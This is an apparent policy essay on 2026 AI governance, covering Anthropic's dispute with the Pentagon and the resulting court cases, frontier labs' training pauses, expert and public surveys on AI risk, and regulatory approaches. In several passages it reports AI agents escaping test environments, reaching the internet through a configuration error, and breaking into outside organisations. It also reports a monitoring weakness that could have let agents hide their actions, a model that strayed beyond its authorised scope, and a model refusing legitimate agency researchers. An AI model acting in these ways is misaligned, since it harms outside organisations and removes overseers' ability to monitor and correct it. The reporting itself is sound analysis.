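Leading developers publish policies on the safeguards they will put in place before they train or release more dangerous systems. Anthropic's policy used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. The company dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and the publication Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

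At most one company can have a significant lead, so if every developer adopted this rule, it would bind at most one of them, and in a close race it would bind none. *Racing to the Precipice* describes a similar situation, in which the leading team's safety depends on its lead.

Amodei's argument that others would build powerful AI nearly as fast partly justifies the rule, since a pause that only lets a less careful company take the lead could make things worse. But each company judges for itself how large its lead is and how careful its rivals are, and it has a stake in both judgments.

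Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

Such a clause could also have a reason besides rivalry. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, one company's refusal does little to limit them. This argument applies to misuse but not to accidents, because a rival's careless release doesn't make OpenAI's own agents any less likely to break out of a test.

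Both clauses are good evidence that the companies expected rivalry to put pressure on their safeguards. Because the clauses are only permissions, they are weak evidence of how far either company has yielded to that pressure.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

On the day Anthropic's new policy took effect, Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about two other limits that the company was refusing to drop. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California later set out the undisputed facts of the dispute in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

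American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave them more freedom than it gave commercial customers, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon didn't treat these terms as a security risk at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

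That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each limit. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) He argued that the law on surveillance is out of date. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also argued that current models aren't reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets without a human. He left open the later use of such weapons, writing that they might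 prove critical to national defence.

The Pentagon said it wanted neither use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and denied any wish to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the two sides were arguing mainly about who decides how the military uses the model. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs the Pentagon's position, accepts that a company can decline the government's business but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. He thinks such control creates uncertainty in operations that depend on the supplier's model (Thayer 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

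At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied Claude was essential to it. He refused on 26 February.

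More than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. In early March, he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

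Anthropic's rivals were more accommodating. OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to loosen safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems, according to Scientific American. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo leaked to The Information, Amodei dismissed that deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just won a customer that Anthropic had lost. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities.

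### Two courts and one set of facts

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, because each law has its own route of appeal.

| Date in 2026 | Court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sued | Anthropic sued |
| 26 March | Lin granted a preliminary injunction | |
| 8 April | | Judges declined to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Lin ruled for Anthropic and made the injunction permanent | |
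| 25 September | | Judges upheld the designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | | The government opposed a rehearing |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon had claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, but the company can't see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. Lin also considered how officials behaved after the designation. The next day, Emil Michael, the official who had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote "we are very close here". The government later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work.

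The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that in April the Washington judges had weighed one company's financial losses against having judges manage military AI during a war, and favoured the government. Their September ruling interpreted a law that covers a risk from "any person", whereas the narrower law in Lin's case concerns adversaries. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority thought Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model afterwards. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy.

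Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers at another agency, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic had since worked with that agency to fix the problem. The majority still thought it reasonable to worry about a model that refuses during a battle, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required hostile intent.

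The contract terms were a form of actor control, with a supplier trying to limit what a state did. They were weak because Anthropic could not monitor the Pentagon or enforce the terms. The majority's concern about training was closer to tool control, since a tendency to refuse stays in the model wherever it is used. A military that wants full authority over its tools therefore has a reason to object to trained refusals as well as contracts.

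Lin's injunction and the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic both remain in force because they concern different laws. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) notes that, for contractors who rely on Claude, the government only had to win once. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports the government's argument that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on 20 November, the day Morse's article appeared, that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk.

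### What one supplier's refusal achieved

Anthropic refused even though Hegseth had told the company that he had other suppliers. Its refusal disproves the claim that a developer always gives in when a rival is ready to replace it.

The refusal probably did much less to limit what the Pentagon can do. Suppose, with invented figures, that four companies can supply a suitable model and each independently has a 50% chance of refusing a particular use. All four would refuse only one time in 16. If each had an 80% chance of refusing, the customer would still find a willing supplier 59% of the time. One company's refusal matters most when there are few other suppliers or when the others follow its lead.

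The Pentagon couldn't easily replace Claude at once. CNBC reported that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. This difficulty gave Anthropic some bargaining power, but it also meant that the company's refusal didn't immediately deprive the military of the tool. Nobody outside the government can say whether the two prohibited uses have become any less likely, especially as the Pentagon denies wanting them.

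Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. In November it raised $81.3 billion on the stock market, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, and its shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day. By then the court in California had blocked the widest measures for almost eight months. The share sale is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic could afford to refuse, because investors never saw what those measures would have done to the company.

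The next supplier may find it harder to refuse the government's demands. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the same law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A manager at a smaller developer that depends on one large defence contract and has no stock-market wealth could reasonably decide that keeping two clauses isn't worth the risk.

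This pressure came more from a customer, the government, than from a rival. Competition strengthened it by giving the government other suppliers to choose from, but the government also used powers that no competitor has. The models of racing firms in an earlier section do not include a buyer who can punish a firm for restraint.

### Companies that stopped

OpenAI paused some of its work twice after its agents escaped their test environments. In August, Heath reported in TIME that the company was moving resources towards safety (*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). OpenAI stopped the trial-and-error training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, announced on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations. For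 several weeks, it had also paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and had teams of agents look for other ways out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool widely used in web software. OpenAI fixed the flaws in its defences, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

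Those repairs make it hard to dismiss the pause as public relations, but it lasted only 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Together with the two weeks in August, OpenAI paused for 25 days. In Gan's scenario, the rule that was best for the labs as a group lengthened the most dangerous period by 51 months, so OpenAI's two pauses come to less than 2% of that delay. Gan's figures depend on rough judgements, but even a delay a tenth as long would be much longer than OpenAI's pauses alone.

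OpenAI ended its pause on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. A competitor that relied on its announcements would have thought the pause lasted three times as long as it did. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms find it harder to stop if they learn too slowly what their rivals are doing.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within the scope that its users had authorised. Dropping the release cost more than a short pause would have, since a company earns nothing from customers on a model it doesn't release. But OpenAI could still study the model and use what it learned to build the next one, so withholding a release doesn't necessarily slow the development of new capabilities.

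Each of these training pauses followed an escape or a break-in, and the company's own staff decided when to end it. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI acted on a test result before the public could use the model, which is what a safety policy is supposed to achieve.

### Proposals to slow down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else. The other two would slow the race more directly, but they require partners.

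Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who owns a competing developer, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

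If racing were the best choice whatever the others did, Altman and Musk would have had little reason to agree. Their answers fit better with the intermediate range in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm would prefer to slow down if the others did too. But agreeing required almost nothing of them. A company that is behind would gain time to catch up if everyone slowed, and a leader could use a common limit to protect its position. The same caution applies to open letters such as "Pacing the Frontier", since signing one doesn't commit a company to any particular delay.

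The promise about evaluators is easier to check. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched everything affecting its product safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the repairs. Evaluators like these can learn things that no rival would otherwise know. To support a joint slowdown, they would also have to be able to report quickly whether a company had stopped or restarted.

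### A strong and smart president

Axios reported that by 14 September Trump had responded to calls for restraint by saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

Trump's version is actor control in its purest form, because everything depends on one controller's character and ability. Voters, Congress and the courts can check a president, but his version doesn't need these outside checks, which actor control relies on elsewhere.

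A strong president can press the same limit on every American developer at once, which no company can do. In the models, a common rule does much more good than restraint by one firm. However, Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, which makes him a competitor as well as a regulator. If he limited American companies, he would have to ask whether China would pull ahead, as Anthropic asks about OpenAI.

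High intelligence also does not make up for a lack of information. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and no president could have acted on that before the company knew. An intelligent person in the White House would have had no better reason than the commanders did to doubt the false report about the Chinese ship.

Relying on the president as the guardrail would also mean relying on voters to keep choosing suitable presidents. If they did so nine times out of ten, which seems generous, the chance of five in a row would be 59%. People would also have to agree on who was suitable. Lin concluded that Trump's order against Anthropic was unlawful retaliation. Whether or not higher courts agree with her, a court had to examine the order, so the president couldn't have been the only guardrail in that case.

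Trump soon went further than his statement. On 29 September, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". The same day, he promised never to "stifle" AI.

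The accord could make careless work easier to notice, but it doesn't limit how fast companies can develop new systems.

### Reasons and causes

The people who made these decisions explained them in terms of safety, values or national security. Each act also has other explanations.

| Act | Reason given | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Agents had escaped, and defences needed repair | Fear of liability; reputation |
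| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | It didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | Customers might not trust it; fear of liability |
| Anthropic's refusal | Surveillance threatens democracy; models are too unreliable for weapons | Reputation with customers and staff; fear of blame for a failed weapon |
| The Pentagon's designation | A restricted model could fail during an operation | Retaliation; a warning to other suppliers |
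| Amodei's pacing proposal | AI is becoming dangerous too quickly | Spreading the cost of caution to rivals; reputation before a stock-market listing |

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the easiest of these cases to interpret, because its motives conflicted. Rivalry and short-term profit both favoured accepting, and the company lost a customer by refusing, so neither motive can have been decisive. But a reputation for caution might have been worth more to Anthropic than the contracts, so the refusal doesn't prove that the company acted on principle alone.

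OpenAI's pauses are harder to interpret, since concern for safety and fear of liability were both reasons to stop. By late October, the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might have a complaint. If OpenAI stopped mainly because it feared lawsuits and bad publicity, it would be less likely to stop over a danger that no outsider had noticed. A government could increase that fear through liability, but it can't do much to make a company care more about safety.

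Rivalry can be an excuse. An executive who wants to release a model early for profit can say that China or another company would do it anyway, and nobody can easily check how close the rival was. A better test would be a case where a developer gave up several months' progress with a competitor close behind, no recent accident and no public attention. None of the pauses in 2026 met all these conditions.

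The claim that every controller races is therefore false. Controllers sometimes accept a short delay, a lost contract or a cancelled product on their own, and some accept more than others, so it matters who is in charge. But they make a long slowdown depend on what their rivals do. Anthropic wrote that condition into its safety policy, and when Amodei called for a slower pace seven months later, the only step he took alone was to let evaluators in.

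## What experts and the public say when asked

Surveys can show whom people expect to prevent harm from AI and who they think should pay for it, but not whether AI is a neutral tool or how likely a disaster is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists how severe 24 kinds of AI risk were, who was most vulnerable to each, and who was most responsible for addressing it.

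### How the study worked

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times without meeting. After each round, the experts see everyone's answers and reasons without names attached, and can then change their own. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to a famous colleague, and the written reasons can clear up misunderstandings. The study ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, panellists saw charts of the ratings, other people's comments, and AI-written summaries of those comments.

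Panellists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research or policy. The researchers wrote to people in their database of authors and conference attendees, asked them to nominate colleagues, used professional networks, and let others volunteer through a public form. Of the 826 people they invited from the database or on a colleague's nomination, 163 completed the survey. Panellists came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. Only nine reported working for a leading AI company. In total, 214 panellists completed all three rounds.

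Panellists rated the severity of only those risks on which they claimed expertise. For example, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, and 68 in competition between developers or states. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

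### Misuse and competition

The table shows the average chance of a catastrophe for five of the risks.

| Risk | What it covers | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People deliberately using AI to attack | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | A few groups gaining most of the power and wealth from AI | 18.0% | 11% |
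| AI pursuing its own goals | Systems acting against what people want | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | Racing by developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Experts gave three risks the same average severity score, 3.49 out of 5: weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and competitive dynamics. Experts who shared the tool view would be expected to rate deliberate attacks well above the other risks. The estimates of 21.0% for attacks and 16.6% for competition are also close, given their 95% intervals of about 15% to 28% and 12% to 22%. When all 272 panellists chose the three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% chose it.

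Safeguards reduced the estimate for competition by more than half and the estimate for attacks by a little over 40%. Racing may be easier to deal with than misuse, and one panellist thought that developers could set up a joint insurance company and police one another through it. But part of the improvement comes from the second scenario's assumption that companies and governments make reasonable efforts, and racing is one of the main reasons they might not.

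The threshold for "catastrophic" is also lower than the word suggests. At least one panellist took it to be $20 billion a year, which is $100 billion spread over five years, and thought that cyberattacks using AI had already passed it. The 21% is therefore partly a forecast of ordinary crime on a large scale, and it would be wrong to quote it as the chance of an attack that kills a million people. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) adds that the separate probabilities should not be added together, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both of the first two rows.

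### Whom the experts held responsible

The panel rated seven groups for responsibility, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily"). Developers of general-purpose AI got a median of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, as did the single group made up of governments, regulators and standards bodies. People affected by AI without necessarily using it mostly got 2 or 3. Users got at most 3 in the results section, but the discussion describes them as having moderate to high responsibility for many risks.

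Vulnerability ratings showed the opposite pattern. Users and affected people got 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, developers typically got 3 or 4, and the companies that supply computing power and data mostly got 2.

Malicious use was one of the areas where the panel agreed most about developers' responsibility. The definition of agreement was fairly loose. At least 90% of ratings had to fall within one point of the median, and a majority had to match it. If the median was 4, a panellist who considered developers only moderately responsible still counted as agreeing. Even so, few panellists can have thought that a user's bad intentions relieve the developer of responsibility.

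This conflicts with the tool view less than it seems to, because Saeri and colleagues' rating combined three things: whether a group ought to act, whether it can act, and how much it contributes to the harm. Someone could blame a fraud entirely on the fraudster and still give the developer a 5 for being best placed to stop the next one. A panellist who gave governments a low rating for fraud thought the question confused two kinds of responsibility, and compared it to holding judges responsible for crimes, when their job is to hold criminals responsible.

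A few panellists defended something close to the tool view. One, writing about discrimination by AI, argued that if the law held knife makers more responsible than attackers, knife makers would end up making blunt knives and attackers would use clubs. This combines the argument from substitution with the point that restrictions make tools worse for legitimate users. It is weaker for hosted models, whose providers can refuse a single request. Another panellist wrote that most toxic content comes from users who prod the AI into producing it. A third thought that call centres, not chatbot makers, should look after workers replaced by chatbots, just as nobody expects solar cell makers to look after coal miners.

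The paper gives no figures for how much ratings changed between rounds, but some panellists explained their changes. One raised the scores for competition after reading others' comments and reflecting that racing could lead to several very severe scenarios. Another moved general-purpose developers from "highly" to "primarily" responsible for people's loss of autonomy, because developers make the basic design decisions. Others read the same comments and kept their minority ratings. The survey also filled in each panellist's previous answers in advance, which saved time but made it easier to leave them unchanged. It is therefore unclear how much of the final agreement came from discussion and how much existed at the start.

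### Selection and shared sources

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel may be more concerned about AI risk than experts in general. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to build a career in AI risk, and probably more likely to answer three rounds of questions about it. Saeri and colleagues also cite research showing that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

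A large panel doesn't solve this problem if its members tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose that the errors of any two of *n* equally accurate experts have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then only as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With 84 experts and an invented correlation of just 0.1, this comes to about nine. With thousands of experts it would still be less than ten. The intervals reported for the estimates don't allow for errors of this kind, because they show only how much the result would vary with a different draw of similar people.

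Shared reading is one likely source of such errors. Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the study, told MIT Sloan that labs and governments have little incentive to slow down because AI development is competitive. This is the reply from competition, and the paper cites *Racing to the Precipice* to support it. If the panellists have read the same models, their belief in an AI race mostly repeats the models' conclusion and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

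The panel's views are better evidence about who is able to act, because judging that depends less on forecasting and more on knowing how companies build and sell AI systems, which many panellists have seen first-hand. But their views on accidents may be out of date, since they gave their last ratings eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Whom the public would make pay

Public opinion affects liability more directly than most questions about AI, because voters elect legislators and juries decide many American lawsuits. In *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults by the advocacy group Demand Progress, respondents chose between two statements about liability. Most (59%) chose the statement that individuals harmed by "misleading, illegal, or otherwise faulty recommendations from AI systems" should be able to hold developers or deployers liable.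 Another 20% chose the statement that Congress should protect AI companies from liability for unintended harm, "for instance helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon", and 21% were unsure.

The question was hardly neutral. The first statement is about bad advice, while agreeing with the second means excusing a company that helped make a weapon of mass destruction. Respondents also had no way to say that the person who built the weapon should be liable instead.

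Other polls with less alarming wording also find majority support for holding companies liable. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* reports that 79% of American voters thought companies should definitely or probably be liable if someone follows a chatbot's advice and is harmed. That question doesn't involve a malicious user either.

YouGov asked the British public about the recent cases in which AI systems broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Asked who was most responsible, 56% chose the company that built and deployed the system, 14% the individual researchers or engineers, 8% government or regulators, and 7% the company whose systems were breached. Most respondents (64%) said companies should be legally liable for damage their AI causes, while only 24% favoured self-regulation by the industry. These answers fit the tool view and its opposite equally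 well, because the company that built the system was also operating it.

Many people seem to want both kinds of control. In an older poll, the AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, 67% wanted to restrict how powerful AI models are, and 65% thought it more important to keep AI away from bad actors than to give everyone its benefits, so at least 32% must have agreed with both. In YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses poll results*, 81% opposed AI giving instructions for making weapons and 7% supported it. Refusing everyone such instructions is tool control, and few people seem to object to it in this case.

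### Jurors who blame the machine

In a more careful study, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans recruited online acted as jurors. Each judged two of four cases of unintended harm, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data. The jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI system.

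Thirty-six percent of the jurors gave some of the fault to the AI, so they evidently didn't see the system as a mere instrument. The researchers then explained that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault in law, and asked the jurors to divide the blame again among the other three.

Some of the AI's share of the blame went to the user or the victim instead of the company in between 27% and 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation. The method could matter in a case like this. Suppose a juror first gives the company 50% of the blame, the AI 30% and the user 20%, then divides the AI's share between the company and the user in the same ratio. The company ends up with 71% and the user with 29%. The user's share has risen by nine points, even though the juror may not think any worse of the user.

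Shifts like this could cost victims money. Under the simplest American rule, a victim who is 10% at fault for a $100,000 injury recovers $90,000, and each further percentage point of blame shifted from the machine to the victim reduces that amount by $1,000. In a final round, a live calculator showed the jurors the dollar effect of their percentages under different liability rules, including some that cut off all compensation at a certain share of fault. The jurors rarely moved a share across one of these thresholds.

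The experiment had no malicious users, so it can't show how jurors would divide the blame between a criminal and the company whose model helped. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. Many people separate blame from payment, much as they do with credit card fraud.

### Tools, systems and trust

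Answers may also depend on the term a survey uses for AI. YouGov's *AI Usage poll results* (2026), from a survey of 1,082 American citizens, include a question about what "publicly available AI tools" should do. The word "tools" suggests a user. Demand Progress asked about "AI systems" and "AI services" that cause harm, which makes the AI the subject and draws less attention to the user. A fair test would put the same question to two random halves of a sample, changing only the term for AI.

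Some survey questions define AI in a way that excludes the people behind it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes questions about humans losing control, and for these it defines "AI system" as the behaviour of the system alone, without the intentions or decisions of its developers or operators. This is a reasonable way to find out what people think of the technology, but high levels of worry on such questions wouldn't show that people fear AI more than they fear its users.

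Experts and the public both want governments to act, but many Americans doubt that theirs will act well. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 77% of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Yet two-thirds of Americans told CBS News that government policy certainly or probably won't ensure that people use AI appropriately. Big majorities also thought that AI companies promote the technology to gain more power for themselves. The public therefore has little confidence in the government or AI companies, the two groups that the Delphi panel considered most responsible. It also shows little support for Trump's idea of the president as the only guardrail. When another Fox News poll asked voters who should regulate AI, 11% chose the president, about as many as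 wanted no regulation.

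## Rules that target the model, the maker, the user or the use

American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 bills about AI in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). These laws differ in what they target. A rule about use restricts what people do with AI, such as screening job applicants. A rule about the model applies to any system with certain technical properties, while a rule about the maker applies to a company because of its size or spending. A rule about the user determines who can have the technology or punishes people who abuse it.

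### Use: punish the attacker, not the hammer

The tool view leads most naturally to rules about use. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Perault (2025) argues that if someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and doesn't dictate how companies make hammers. Lawmakers also didn't regulate the technical protocols behind websites and email, and held people liable for what they did with them. Fraud and civil rights violations are already illegal with or without AI, so Perault would rather train prosecutors than write new rules for developers, which he says would hurt startups more than large companies. His firm invests in startups and so has an interest in this conclusion, but his point about existing law is correct.

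The history leaves out cars, aircraft and medicines, though. Governments regulate how companies make these products because a defect can hurt a customer who uses them properly. An AI agent that breaks into another company's servers without being asked is more like a defective car than a hammer.

"Use" also covers two kinds of rule, which Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI at the White House, separates in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*. A conduct rule bans an act such as fraud, whatever tool the offender chooses. A use rule applies only when AI is involved. For example, the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. A teacher can guess a pupil's mood by looking at them, but ChatGPT might break the law by doing the same through a phone's camera. Ball prefers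 conduct rules and finds the emotion rule absurd. But a camera can watch every face in a school all day, which a teacher can't do, so the distinction is less arbitrary than he suggests.

Rules that target the use of AI can create a lot of paperwork. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes HB 1709, a bill that Texas lawmakers considered until March 2025. It would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affects access to jobs, loans and other important services. A social network's algorithm determines who sees a job advertisement, so a company might have needed both documents just to post a vacancy there. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk uses to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026).

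Conduct rules avoid the paperwork but take effect only after the harm. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI agents commit 10,000 successful frauds a day. If the law bound only the fraudsters, the police would have to respond to every case, while the developer would have little obligation to prevent the next one. Ball still expects prosecution to remain the main response to crimes involving AI, but he thinks it unjust to put the whole burden on the police and the taxpayer.

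Neither kind of rule does much about a fault in the model itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that users can rarely detect a model's tendency to deceive and may themselves be its victims.

### Model: California's veto and Europe's threshold

The best argument for rules about models is that a developer can fix a dangerous property once, before the model reaches millions of people. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, was based on this argument. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. They would also have needed a way to turn off models under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed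 by Silicon Valley* (2024).

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Gavin Newsom argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones, so a law aimed at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". His other main objection was that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a risky setting or with sensitive data.

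These objections support opposite remedies, since the bill covered too little if small models are also dangerous and too much if most uses of a large model are harmless. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that if developers build unsafe systems, nobody can enforce limits on what users do with them. That is largely true of open-weight models, but the provider of a hosted model can enforce some limits imperfectly.

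A more practical problem is that a threshold based on training compute may miss capable models. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that "thinks" before it answers, and a smaller version, o1-mini. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, o1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell outside SB 1047. Such models also improve when they get more computing power to think about each answer, which a training threshold doesn't measure. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing power used to produce artificial training data.

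A compute threshold also becomes outdated. Ball estimated in 2025 that algorithms were becoming about 400% more efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to produce today would take a fifth as many next year and a twenty-fifth the year after, well below the threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would push many ordinary models above it.

Lawmakers could instead base the rule on a model's dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

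The EU adopted a threshold anyway, and its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that legislators first wrote the Act for AI systems with a specific purpose and added general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out. They never adapted the definition of a "serious incident" to models.

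Gardhouse and colleagues find that relatively little of the Act addresses malicious misuse, while the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models calls for extensive measures against it. They also argue that the Act rests on the assumption that an AI system's risks stay fairly stable after release. This assumption fits agents poorly because an agent's risks depend on the tools and tasks it is given later.

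### Maker: treat AI companies like banks

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies, such as those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They contrast medicines with banks, whose riskiness depends on what they do every day. American regulators approve medicines one at a time because a pill that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous if the company changes how it operates.

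They think an AI developer is more like a bank. A developer might let a foreign government steal its methods, hire a saboteur, combine two fairly safe models into a dangerous system, or use a powerful model internally without releasing it. A rule that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

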